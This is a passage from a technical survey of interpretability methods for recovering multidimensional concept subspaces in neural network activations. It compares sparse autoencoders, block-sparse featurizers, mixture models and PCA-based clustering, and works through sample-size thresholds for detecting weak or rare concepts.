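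Two blocks at layer 4 and four of the 13 at layer 9 had no clear interpretation. In one of the unclear blocks at layer 4, almost all activations pointed the same way and differed mainly in length. A block at layer 8 with the same pattern had the largest effect of any block in the test of the subject's position, so a block can matter even when its meaning is unclear. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports a related result for subspaces trained to represent chosen properties. After training one subspace for content and another for category, the remaining dimensions worked best for retrieving style, which the training had not used.

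### Stored knowledge and knowledge from the context

Huang and Hahn had no comparably detailed circuits for larger models, so they created a conflict between the context and what the model learned in training. The model reads "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and later has to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". It can copy "Literature" from the context or answer "Physics" from training. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied about 60 percent of the time.

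One kind of patch came from prompts with an invented name in both places. The model has no stored facts about an invented person, but it can still copy the prize from the context. The other kind came from prompts with an invented name only in the first sentence, so the context no longer contains information about Planck. Huang and Hahn used over 500 prize winners for each model and patched each block at all tokens at once.

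In Qwen, applying the first kind of patch to one 256-dimensional block made the model copy from the context every time, while the second kind left its answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional block affected only copying. Gemma-2-2B also had blocks where one kind of patch had a strong effect and the other had a negligible effect. With random rotations, PCA or the original coordinates, blocks that mattered for one kind of patch tended to matter for the other too.

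This is good evidence that NDM can separate two mechanisms, but the blocks may not contain the knowledge itself. For example, a block that affects copying might only record that a name has appeared before. Huang and Hahn also chose the best of several training settings for each model.

### Orthogonal blocks of at least 32 dimensions

NDM rotates the raw activations, and a rotation preserves angles, so NDM can separate subspaces only if they are already perpendicular. Szabó and Lőrincz avoid this restriction by whitening the data first, after which a rotation is always enough to separate independent subspaces. Adding a whitening step to NDM might help, but it would give directions that are mostly noise as much weight as any others.

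Whitening does not help when the groups need more dimensions than the space has. When Huang and Hahn gave the toy network four groups and only ten dimensions, it put two of the groups in the same dimensions. Even with enough dimensions, groups that were inactive three quarters of the time no longer had fully perpendicular subspaces, because the groups were rarely active together. Huang and Hahn ran NDM only on toy networks whose groups were clearly perpendicular. A language model presumably has many variables that seldom matter, such as the key of a piece of music, and would gain little from reserving separate dimensions for each.

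*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the assumption some theoretical support. It predicts one orthogonal subspace for each factor behind the text, provided the factors are conditionally independent. One of the paper's tests is whether the subspaces' dimensions add up. Two perpendicular three-dimensional subspaces together span six dimensions, while two that share a direction span only five. Many concepts in language are related, though, so they may not meet the independence condition.

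Block size is a more immediate limit. In GPT-2, blocks start at 32 dimensions and can only grow, so there can be at most 24. The starting size was 64 in Qwen and 72 in Gemma. A concept with one or two dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, always shares its block with at least 30 other dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect models to keep variables with few values, such as sentiment, in very small subspaces, and they suggest trying smaller blocks.

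Distances within a block of 32 dimensions would still separate groups much better than distances in the full space. In the earlier example, two groups have means 4 units apart along one of 4,096 directions. If a block contains that direction and 31 directions of noise, an activation is closer to one from its own group than to one from the other group about 76 percent of the time within the block, compared with 53 percent in the full space.

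However, the rotation has to put the whole concept direction in one block, and merging will not correct a split. At the threshold that worked best in GPT-2, two 32-dimensional blocks merge only if they share about 3.7 bits of information. A concept that is either present or absent can account for at most 1 bit, so two blocks that split such a concept will stay separate unless they share much other information.

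## Activations that contain several concepts at once

Superposition implies that a single activation is a sum of contributions from several concepts. The main objection to clustering activations at all is that clustering methods, though they can find any number of overlapping subspaces, put each activation in only one. NDM gives every activation a position in each of its subspaces, but the subspaces must be perpendicular, so their dimensions cannot add up to more than the dimension of the activation space.

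### A union of lines and a sum of lines

Suppose one concept lies along the x-axis and another along the y-axis. If each activation contains only one of them, it lies on one of the two axes. The activations then form a union of two lines, which sparse subspace clustering (SSC) can separate. If each activation contains both concepts, with strengths a and b, it equals

(a, 0) + (0, b) = (a, b).

As a and b vary, these points fill the plane. The activation (3, 2) is on neither axis, so neither line is the right cluster for it. A method that searches for subspaces would return the whole plane as one group, which describes the points correctly but merges the two concepts.

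Concepts are often inactive, and an activation with only one active concept still lies on that concept's line, but such activations become rare when there are many concepts. If four of 128 concepts are active at a time, there are 10.7 million possible combinations, each with its own joint subspace. The activations lie on a union of these subspaces, but a sample of 300,000 activations would miss at least 97 percent of the subspaces.

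Cluster centres can also lie away from the points that represent a single concept. Suppose a model places the weekdays and the months on circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes. For text that mentions both, telling every combination apart takes 84 clusters. Each centre then includes a month part of length 1, so it lies at distance 1 from the weekday circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the month part is never shorter than δ, and every centre is within ε of a possible activation, then every centre is at least δ − ε from the weekday circle. Seven clusters, one for each weekday, could have centres on the circle because the months would average out, but they would not distinguish the months.

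Averaging the centres does not separate the concepts either. The point halfway between Monday in January and Wednesday in March lies inside both circles and corresponds to no weekday or month. An MFA averages the centres in this way when an activation could have come from more than one region, because its responsibilities add up to 1. *Structuring Sparsity* explains that these weights measure uncertainty about which single region the activation came from, so they cannot represent several concepts present together.

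### When a sparse autoencoder captures a subspace

An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of dictionary entries, so it can represent several concepts at once. But each entry is a single direction, and the weekdays need a plane. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a concept that needs more than one dimension. In capture, a small fixed group of entries, with no more entries than the subspace has dimensions, rebuilds every value of the concept. In shattering, different entries cover different parts of the concept, such as one entry for each weekday. In dilution, the sets of active entries overlap from one value to the next, but no small group accounts for the whole concept.

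They also give a condition for capture. Suppose a concept lies in a k-dimensional subspace, and k dictionary entries span exactly that subspace. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two entries in the dictionary. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the SAE rebuilds the concept with a small error, then an ideal sparse decoder captures the concept with an error of the same order. The limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/5 for three dimensions. Below it, the entries outside the group differ too much from those inside to take their place.

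This condition is closely related to the recovery guarantees for SSC, with dictionary entries in place of the other data points. SSC itself fails on activations that are sums of several concepts, because the weights for each activation have to involve the subspaces of all its active concepts.

The theorem is hard to apply to a real SAE. It assumes that the dictionary already contains the right k entries, and its ideal decoder can use negative strengths, which most SAEs cannot. With non-negative strengths, reaching every point in a plane takes at least three directions, and any three directions in a plane include a pair with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 1/2, which is above the limit. The theorem also covers only one concept at a time. For an activation with 64 active entries, the same condition would require μ to be below 1/127, or 0.008. But any dictionary of 32,768 directions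 in 4,096 dimensions, the size of many SAEs trained by Bhalla and colleagues, contains a pair with a similarity of at least 0.015.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why an SAE that activates too few entries has to split a concept. Suppose the concept has d dimensions and the SAE uses at most k entries for it at a time, with k less than d. To keep the error below ε for a contribution of length t, the dictionary needs at least

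C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

entries, where C does not depend on ε. For a three-dimensional concept and one active entry, halving the error therefore requires about four times as many entries. With three active entries, three directions are enough for perfect reconstruction.

For a circle, keeping the error below 10 percent takes 16 evenly spaced directions if only one entry is active at a time and its strength can be negative. Keeping the error below 1 percent takes 158. Two directions suffice if both can be active at once. The bound applies only to concepts whose values fill a patch of directions in their subspace. There are only seven days of the week, so seven entries could represent them exactly if each day always produced the same contribution.

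The training objective can also favour splitting when enough entries are available. Many SAEs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries' strengths. To rebuild the point (3, 3), two entries along the axes need a strength of 3 each, for a total of 6, while a single diagonal entry needs only 4.24. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such an entry can lower the average objective even though the axes already span the plane. Their proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest entries and have no such penalty.

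Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic 128-dimensional activations, each the sum of points from four of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. As they increased the number of active entries from 3 to 25, the SAEs first shared entries among unrelated shapes, then captured the shapes better, and finally showed dilution. This was a mild test of superposition because the 48 subspaces have at most 126 dimensions in total, so they could all have been perpendicular in 128 dimensions.

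They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined how the SAEs represented concepts such as temperature, colour, weekday and year. The reconstruction of a concept kept improving as they added entries, even well past the dimension of its subspace, which is a sign of dilution. For the concept of year, most SAEs had some entries that followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that followed the decade. Different SAEs divided a concept among their entries differently, but each SAE's entries together arranged the concept's values in much the same way. A researcher who reads one entry at a time may therefore be seeing an arbitrary part of a fairly stable structure.

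### Clustering the dictionary

One approach is to cluster the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the activations. An activation can use many directions, so it no longer needs a single label, although each direction still does. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

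Clustering the dictionary also requires less memory than SSC. A graph over 32,768 entries takes about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per pair, regardless of the number of activations.

However, cosine similarity is not a reliable way to group entries. Two perpendicular entries that together span a concept's plane have a similarity of zero, like two unrelated entries, and entries for opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared cosine similarity with four measures based on when entries are active. They used labels to help choose three entries each for colours, weekdays and temperature, then checked whether entries for the same concept formed visible blocks in a similarity matrix. Cosine similarity and the correlation between strengths failed to show the blocks. The clearest blocks came from the probability that one entry is active when another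 is, and from an Ising model. The test was small, with nine hand-picked entries, but it is enough to show that cosine similarity can fail.

The Ising model, which comes from physics, describes which entries are active together:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ )

where sᵢ is 1 if entry i is active and −1 if it is not. The number hᵢ accounts for how often the entry is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relationship between two entries after accounting for all the others. In capture, the entries of a concept are active together and have positive couplings. In shattering, they replace one another and have negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues group entries by the absolute size of the couplings, so they can also group entries that are never active together, such as those for Monday and Tuesday.

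But unrelated entries can also exclude one another. Entries for French text and Python code would rarely be active together, although they are not two values of one concept. Bhalla and colleagues therefore check whether the activity of each group has only a few main dimensions. Exclusion is also hard to detect between rare entries. Two entries that are each active on one token in 10,000 would coincide by chance only once in 100 million tokens, so it would take several hundred million tokens to notice that they coincide less often than that.

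On one SAE for Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which Bhalla and colleagues had already identified with labels. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was. They still call grouping after training an unreliable workaround, because many entries respond to a mixture of values. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports little success with similar couplings on SAEs for vision models.

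### Learning directions in groups

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) learns the groups during training. Its dictionary consists of blocks of b directions each, and it models an activation as

x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + … + ε

where D holds the directions of one block, z holds the activation's b coordinates in that block, and ε is noise. For most blocks, all the coordinates are zero. An ordinary SAE is nearly the same model with b = 1, except that most SAEs do not allow negative coordinates.

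A BSF selects the active blocks by the length of each block's coordinate vector z. For example, a block with coordinates (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) has length 0.98, so it is stronger than a block with coordinates (0.9, 0, 0) and length 0.9, even though the second block has the largest single coordinate. Length is the natural choice because it stays the same when the directions within a block are rotated. The individual coordinates change under rotation, as they do in an MFA or an NDM block, so *Structuring Sparsity* applies PCA to a block's contributions before interpreting them.

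*Structuring Sparsity* derives the objective from a simple probability model. Each block is inactive with probability 1 − π, and otherwise its coordinates are spread evenly over a ball of volume V. If the noise has variance σ² and the dictionary is known, the most probable coordinates minimise

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log( V(1 − π)/π ).

The penalty for activating a block increases with the block's dimension, because V grows with the dimension. With π = 0.01 and a ball of radius 10, the penalty is 7.6σ² for a one-dimensional block and 12.9σ² for a three-dimensional block. Three one-dimensional blocks would have a total penalty of 22.8σ², so a single three-dimensional block has a smaller penalty for a concept that needs all three directions.

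Finding the best set of blocks exactly is intractable in general, so *Structuring Sparsity* tests three approximations:

- The Vanilla BSF learns separate matrices for computing the coordinates and for rebuilding the activation, and keeps the k longest blocks.
- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the k longest, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for both steps, apart from a single scaling factor.
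- The Group Lasso BSF shortens every block by a learned threshold and removes those that reach zero. With a threshold of 2, the coordinates (3, 4) have their length reduced from 5 to 3 and become (1.8, 2.4).

Dalili and Mahdavi apply the same idea to language models in their subspace-aware sparse autoencoders (SASA). SASA keeps a fixed number of the strongest groups and penalises the sum of singular values, which encourages each group to use fewer dimensions. They prove that, in an idealised setting with only one concept, a single group that recovers the concept's subspace minimises the objective. This supports using groups for multidimensional concepts, but it does not show that SASA can separate several concepts, because the setting does not include activations that are sums of concepts.

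In layer 8 of Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE entries and 8 SASA groups that responded to month names. The 12 main entries accounted for 28 percent of the selected entries' total strength, while the 2 main groups accounted for 67 percent of the selected groups' total length. Within the strongest group, the average positions of the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

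On GPT-2, SASA had less absorption than SAEs of matched budget. Absorption is a fault in which the entry for a broad concept stays inactive because a more specific entry activates in its place. A few SASA coordinates also predicted the members of a family of concepts more accurately, but SASA reconstructed the activations less well. *Structuring Sparsity*, which tested only vision models, suggests that plain block sparsity may not suit language.

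### The planted-manifold test

In a real network, nobody knows the true contribution of each concept to an activation. *Structuring Sparsity* therefore tested the methods on synthetic data with 128 known concepts in 128 dimensions. Half were straight lines, and the rest were curved shapes in two or three dimensions, such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen concepts, with no noise. The concepts' subspaces had about 240 dimensions in total, so they had to overlap.

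For each concept, the test used the block whose activity best predicted when the concept was present, and measured how much of the variance in the concept's contribution that block alone could reconstruct. For the SAE, it used as many entries as the concept had dimensions. The ceiling comes from a reconstruction that is given the true subspaces and which of them are active. SMixAE is another recent autoencoder with multidimensional units.

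| Method | Average variance recovered per concept |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.99 |
| Three versions of BSF | 0.93–0.97 |
| MFA, decoded additively | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, modified to select blocks like a BSF | 0.85 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |

Additive decoding raises the MFA's recovery from 0.38 to 0.88. It selects several of the MFA's learned subspaces for each activation and finds the combination that fits best, with an optional short period of further training. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from allowing only one region per activation, and the learned subspaces are a useful starting point.

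However, the test data came from the sum model, which a BSF assumes. The test shows that a BSF can recover concepts if activations are sums of this kind, but it provides no evidence that a network's activations are such sums. Data from a mixture of separate regions would presumably favour the MFA. The other conditions also made recovery easier, since all concepts had the same average size and each method used the best configuration found in a search.

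Real activations provide only indirect evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that an MFA explained about 55 percent of the variance, compared with about 85 percent for most of their SAEs. A gap is expected if activations are sums of several concepts, but it also depends on the size and training of the MFA and SAEs. In a comparison by Shafran and colleagues, the gap was much smaller at layer 22, and the MFA had the lower error at layer 8.

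Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated the synthetic test with a Grassmannian BSF that had 256 three-dimensional blocks. They also added a version of the test in which some concepts tended to occur together, and tried two methods for grouping SAE entries after training.

| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single entries | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
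| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF score is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 in the original test, possibly because Jerpelea and Ananthram used a standard configuration, while *Structuring Sparsity* reported the best one for each method. When concepts are independent, grouping the SAE entries closes much of the gap between the SAE and the BSF, so comparing a BSF with single SAE entries exaggerates its advantage. The BSF has a clearer advantage when concepts occur together, because grouping by joint activity can then put two concepts in one group.

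### How many dimensions a concept needs

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction alone cannot determine the right block size. *Structuring Sparsity* instead uses description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a given accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to specify the active blocks, their coordinates, the reconstruction error, and a share of the dictionary.

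Specifying which parts are active takes fewer bits when directions are grouped into blocks. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes 164 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same number of directions would need 497 bits to specify which 48 of its 24,576 entries are active.

The tests used the final layer of a version of DINOv3 with 768-dimensional activations. With an allowed error of 20 percent of the variance, which barely affected image classification or segmentation, the Grassmannian BSF needed fewer bits than the SAE for every dictionary size and number of active blocks. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. In these comparisons, the SAE had as many entries as the BSF had blocks, so a BSF with three-dimensional blocks had three times as many directions. The calculation includes the bits for the extra coordinates, but it spreads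 the bits for the larger dictionary over all the training tokens.

The result is less clear for the Vanilla BSF, whose best block size was one, two or three, depending on the setting. With blocks of size one, the model is an SAE with signed strengths, so in some settings grouping brought no benefit. *Structuring Sparsity* describes the minima as shallow and only the general direction of the effect as reliable.

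A separate measure, the stable rank, estimates how many dimensions each block uses. It is 1 if a block's coordinates vary along one direction and b if they vary equally in all b directions. For DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* concludes that concepts in DINOv3 are typically two- to four-dimensional.

That conclusion depends on the measure. Stable rank gives weaker directions very little weight compared with the strongest one. When the same study measured effective rank, 16-dimensional blocks used about ten dimensions in the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions and fewer than three in the Group Lasso version. A large block may also contain more than one concept, so neither measure necessarily gives the dimension of a single concept.

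A concept can also need many more dimensions than the number of values that specify it. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Individual neurons and SAE entries each cover a narrow range of angles, but a single 16-dimensional BSF block covered all of them. Orientation is one number, but as the curve turned through a full circle, the block's response contained loops that went round once, twice and three times, with 59, 18 and 12 percent of its variance. Each loop needs two dimensions, so the three together need six. A control that replaced everything except the loop that went round once with noise of equal strength left only 0.04 percent of the variance in each of the other two, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

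### Concepts that split across blocks

Training may split a concept across several blocks even when one block has enough dimensions to hold it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs on the same synthetic data with different random starting values. In each run, a concept needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight to capture 80 percent of its variance. Every concept fit in a single block in at least one run, so a single block could represent each of them. When a concept was split between two blocks, they usually captured nearly perpendicular parts of it.

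Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 did not prevent splitting. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and with eight active blocks for four concepts, every concept split. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks through training and found that both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same concept early on, with partly overlapping subspaces, and then moved apart. They suggest that each block learns most from the activations for which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other. But they do not fully understand why the pairs persist, since the two blocks reconstruct the concept best together, but only a limited number of blocks can be active at once.

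The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block already selected. Two blocks that share a concept therefore can't be selected together, so each has to learn the whole concept. If their subspaces then become similar enough, the block that has been selected over the other more often keeps the concept permanently. On the correlated synthetic data, the share of well-recovered concepts rose from 77 to 90 percent.

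Blocks that are too large cause the opposite problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks that each contained up to three separate one-dimensional concepts. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training did not match concepts to blocks of the right size under any of four selection rules. Training placed concepts in blocks early and left them there, because moving a concept to another block would have temporarily increased the error.

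Features also split in real networks. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, which links images with text, most features they examined were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the expected effect on labelled images.

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) use labels to encourage the model to represent each concept in one group. They start some groups from image patches that contain a known type of object, then train groups to respond to that object and reconstruct how it differs from its surroundings. For the labelled objects, this gives up the main advantage of unsupervised discovery, so they also tested categories left out of the guidance. At a false-positive rate of about 5 percent, the best single group for each of these categories detected 66 percent of the image crops containing the object,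 compared with 59 percent for a Vanilla BSF trained with the same object losses but without the guided starting point or adaptive weighting.

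## How weak a concept can be before clustering misses it

Chang and Krutsylo's guided groups start from labelled objects. Without labels, whether a method can find a concept direction depends on how far the concept shifts activations, how often it appears, how many activations there are, and how much those activations vary in other directions.

For methods that rely on variance, how common a concept is and how far it shifts activations combine into one number. A concept that is present in a share π of activations and shifts them by δ adds π(1 − π)δ² to the variance along its direction. For two equal groups 4 units apart, the added variance is ¼ × 16 = 4.

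### The spectral threshold

PCA estimates variances from a sample, and in many dimensions even a sample of pure noise seems to vary more in some directions than in others. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives when a real direction stands out from this effect. In his model, each data point is normal noise plus a random multiple of one fixed vector. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each of d directions and the fixed vector adds variance β along its own. With n data points, the first principal component begins to align with the vector when

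β > √(d/n).

Below this threshold, the component is unrelated to the vector. Above it, the squared cosine of the angle between them is

(nβ²/d − 1) / (nβ²/d + β).

These formulas hold in the limit of large n and d. Researchers call the threshold the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who analysed complex-valued data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Nadler assumes only that the random multiple has a finite fourth moment, so the multiple can take just two values, as when a concept is either present or absent.

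With β = 4 and d = 4,096, the threshold is n = 4,096/4² = 256. At that sample size, noise with a true variance of 1 produces a component with an apparent variance of (1 + √(d/n))² = 25. The concept's true variance is 5, but its apparent variance, (1 + β)(1 + d/(nβ)), is also 25. As n increases, the noise component's apparent variance falls faster than the concept's.

| Activations | Cosine with the concept direction | New activations put in the wrong group |
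|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 | 0.41 | 21% |
| 1,024 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 4,096 | 0.87 | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 2.3% |

The error in the last row matches that of a researcher who knows the direction. In the same example, comparing pairwise distances identifies the right group only 53 percent of the time, however many activations there are. PCA does better because it combines information from the whole sample.

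In a finite sample the transition is not perfectly sharp, but Nadler finds that the leading component can still suddenly stop aligning with the true direction when the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds the signal eigenvalue.

Löffler, Wein and Bandeira (2020), in *Computationally efficient sparse clustering*, note that below this threshold no method, PCA or otherwise, can in general recover two equal groups consistently without further information, even with unlimited computing time. An example of such information is that the groups differ in only a few coordinates.

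### Rare concepts

If only 1 percent of activations contain the concept, the added variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 16 = 0.158. The threshold rises to 4,096/0.158², or about 163,000 activations. With 200,000 activations the cosine is about 0.40, and with a million it is 0.90.

A fixed number of examples of the concept is therefore not enough. The balanced concept reaches the threshold with 128 examples, while the rare one needs about 1,630. For rare concepts, the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the frequency and the inverse fourth power of the separation, so halving the separation requires 16 times as many activations. With 100 million activations, the number Shafran and colleagues used, a 4-unit shift reaches the threshold at a frequency of about one in 2,500.

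If the same 163,000 activations were labeled, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept would have a cosine of about 0.93 with the concept direction. Without labels, PCA on these activations is only just starting to align with that direction.

K-means with two clusters misses the rare concept even with unlimited data. Separating the 1 percent of examples with the concept from the rest lowers the average squared distance by about 0.16, whereas splitting the data in half along any noise direction lowers it by 0.64. The best split divides the data along the concept direction, because the variance there is slightly higher, but it cuts near the middle. Examples of the concept make up about 2 percent of one cluster and almost none of the other. The direction between the two centres would be informative, but someone reading through the clusters would hardly notice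 the concept.

### When other directions vary more

Now suppose that 50 other directions, perpendicular to the concept direction and unrelated to the concept, each have a variance of 25. The balanced concept's total variance is 5, so it ranks 51st, and keeping only the first 50 principal components discards it. Two-cluster k-means also fails to separate the groups, because it splits one of the stronger directions instead, for the reason given earlier. More data does not change either result.

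The concept is still present further down the list of components. Nadler cites a result that, when there are several planted directions, each one produces its own eigenvalue, distinct from the noise, if its total variance is above 1 + √(d/n). With 10,000 activations, the apparent variance is at most about 2.7 for the noise components, 5.5 for the concept, and about 25.4 for the stronger directions. The 51st component has a cosine of about 0.94 with the concept direction. A researcher who looked at the components one at a time would find two clear peaks in that one.

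PCA could also fail to isolate the concept's direction in other ways. If ten more directions also had a variance of 5, PCA would find the 11-dimensional subspace containing them and the concept, but it could not distinguish the concept's direction from others within that subspace. Superposition causes a similar problem. If two independent concepts of equal strength have directions 60 degrees apart, the leading components are the sum and difference of those directions, and neither matches the direction of either concept.

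It may therefore be better to treat the leading components as one subspace than to interpret each one separately. *SuperPCA* (2026) found that the span of several leading components contains considerable information about the true directions long before the individual components converge. But running k-means within that span would not help in the example. Even with exactly the right 51 dimensions, an activation is closer to one from its own group than to one from outside it only 51 percent of the time, because the 50 stronger directions still account for most of the distance.

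### What remains after whitening

Whitening gives all directions the same variance, so PCA can't rank them, whatever the sample size. This removes the advantage of the 50 stronger directions, but also the extra variance that the concept adds. The groups are still 4 standard deviations apart along the direction that separates them, because whitening shrinks the separation and the spread within each group by the same factor.

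Whitening preserves the concept's two-peaked shape. Excess kurtosis, which measures one aspect of shape, is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution. Along the concept direction, the average fourth power before whitening is 16 + 24 + 3 = 43 and the variance is 5, so the excess kurtosis is 43/25 − 3 = −1.28. Rescaling does not change this value, so it is the same after whitening.

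Projection pursuit searches for directions in which the data looks least like a normal distribution, such as those with excess kurtosis far from zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) is independent subspace analysis with a single variable in each hidden group. Neither method ranks directions by variance. ICA can also at least approximately separate the two concepts 60 degrees apart, because whitening makes the directions of independent variables nearly perpendicular when the noise is small.

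However, the signal is very hard to detect in directions far from the concept direction. At an angle θ to the concept direction, the excess kurtosis is only −1.28 cos⁴θ. A typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of about 1/64 with the concept direction, so its excess kurtosis is less than one ten-millionth in magnitude, and a search that starts there has almost no signal to follow.

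A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. One simple form of ICA computes a covariance matrix in which each whitened activation has a weight equal to its squared length minus d. If every other direction is normal, the expected value of this matrix is 2 in all directions except the concept's, where it is 2 − 1.28. Sampling error in each entry has a standard deviation of about √(2d/n). The concept stands out when 1.28 exceeds √d times that error, which gives

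n > 2d²/1.28² ≈ 20 million.

The threshold before whitening, in the example with equal noise, was 256.

Reducing the dimensions first removes the need for most of these activations. If PCA keeps the top 100 components and the researcher whitens only those, the same formula gives about 12,000 activations. This works in the example because the concept ranks 51st by variance, but it would fail for a concept ranked below the top 100.

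Excess kurtosis also depends on how often the concept occurs. It is about +1.8 for the concept present in 1 percent of activations, so a search for two equal peaks, which have negative excess kurtosis, would look for the wrong sign. It is zero at a frequency of about 21 percent, where a method would have to use the asymmetry of the distribution instead.

Small samples also create false discoveries. With 4,096 or fewer linearly independent activations in 4,096 dimensions, any division into two groups has a direction along which one group projects to exactly +1 and the other to −1, even if the data is pure noise. A clean separation is therefore evidence of a concept only if the same direction also separates activations that were not used to find it.

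Theory suggests that some of this difficulty is unavoidable for practical algorithms. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) cites lower bounds showing that an unknown noise covariance creates an additional gap between what is possible in principle and what a broad class of efficient algorithms can do.

### Concepts confined to few coordinates

A method might need fewer activations if it could assume that the groups differ in only a few coordinates. *Subspace clustering in high-dimensions* (Pesce, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses this case for k equally common groups with unit noise. The group centres are nonzero in only a fraction ρ of the d coordinates. The signal strength λ is half the squared distance between two centres. A method succeeds if it assigns activations to groups better than chance.

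Their analysis divides signal strengths into three ranges. In the impossible range, the data does not contain enough information for any method. In the easy range, approximate message passing (AMP) succeeds. AMP alternates between estimating the group memberships and the centres, and it makes use of the sparsity. Between these is a hard range, in which recovery is possible in principle but the best known efficient algorithm does no better than guessing. For a small ρ and many groups, the boundaries are

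possible in principle: λ ≈ √(−kρ log ρ) · √(d/n)

efficient: λ = k√(d/n).

The first formula is accurate for about ten or more groups. The second does not contain ρ, so sparsity does not lower the point at which AMP begins to work. For two groups, this point is the same as the spectral threshold. The running example has λ = 8 and again gives n = 256.

For ten groups whose centres are 1 standard deviation apart and nonzero in 1 percent of 4,096 coordinates, these formulas imply that about 7,500 activations contain enough information to beat chance, but that AMP needs 1.6 million. Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm needs that many.

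Sparsity still improves accuracy in some cases. Pesce and colleagues compared PCA with sparse PCA, which penalises directions that use many coordinates, in simulations with two groups, 8,000 points and 4,000 coordinates. Sparse PCA was only marginally better when the centres were nonzero in 18 percent of the coordinates, but clearly better when they were nonzero in 5 percent.

The explanation Even and colleagues offer for the gap is similar to the circularity Kriegel and colleagues described. Efficient algorithms seem to need a signal strong enough to reveal the relevant coordinates before the groups are known. An exhaustive search can try every grouping, and the relevant coordinates are much easier to identify once the grouping is right.

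The outlook is better when the number of relevant coordinates, s, is very small. Löffler and colleagues study two equal groups with centres at θ and −θ. Their algorithm finds a sparse leading direction and assigns each point by the sign of its projection. Apart from a constant, and as long as no single coordinate of θ is large, the algorithm needs

n > s² log d / ‖θ‖⁴,

while PCA needs d/‖θ‖⁴. They also give evidence that below the PCA threshold no efficient algorithm can do much better.

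The separation cancels when one compares the two conditions, so sparsity reduces the required sample only if s² log d is well below d. In 4,096 dimensions, the concept must therefore occupy well below about 22 coordinates. The earlier example, a concept spread over 16 coordinates, would reduce the required sample by a factor of two at most, and the unknown constant could cancel that reduction. A concept on four coordinates might need up to 30 times fewer activations.

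A simpler approach, diagonal thresholding, keeps the coordinates with the largest variances and runs PCA on those. In the 16-coordinate example, the relevant coordinates have a variance of 1.25, and the other 4,080 have a variance of 1. Telling the relevant coordinates apart from the others with the highest measured variances takes roughly 400 activations, which is more than PCA on all the coordinates needs to begin aligning with the concept's direction.

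Löffler and colleagues find that efficient algorithms can succeed below the spectral threshold, which seems to conflict with the results of Pesce and colleagues. Pesce and colleagues explain that they assume a fixed fraction of coordinates is relevant, while the more favourable results need the number of relevant coordinates, s, to stay below roughly √n. In their own simulations below the threshold, diagonal thresholding and sparse PCA both beat chance when s was very small and dropped to chance as s approached √n.

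All of this concerns the original coordinates, so it suits neurons or the entries of a sparse autoencoder better than the residual stream.

### Sparse k-means

Sparse k-means, which Witten and Tibshirani introduced in 2010, selects coordinates while it clusters. It gives each coordinate a weight wⱼ of zero or more and maximises

w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w_dB_d

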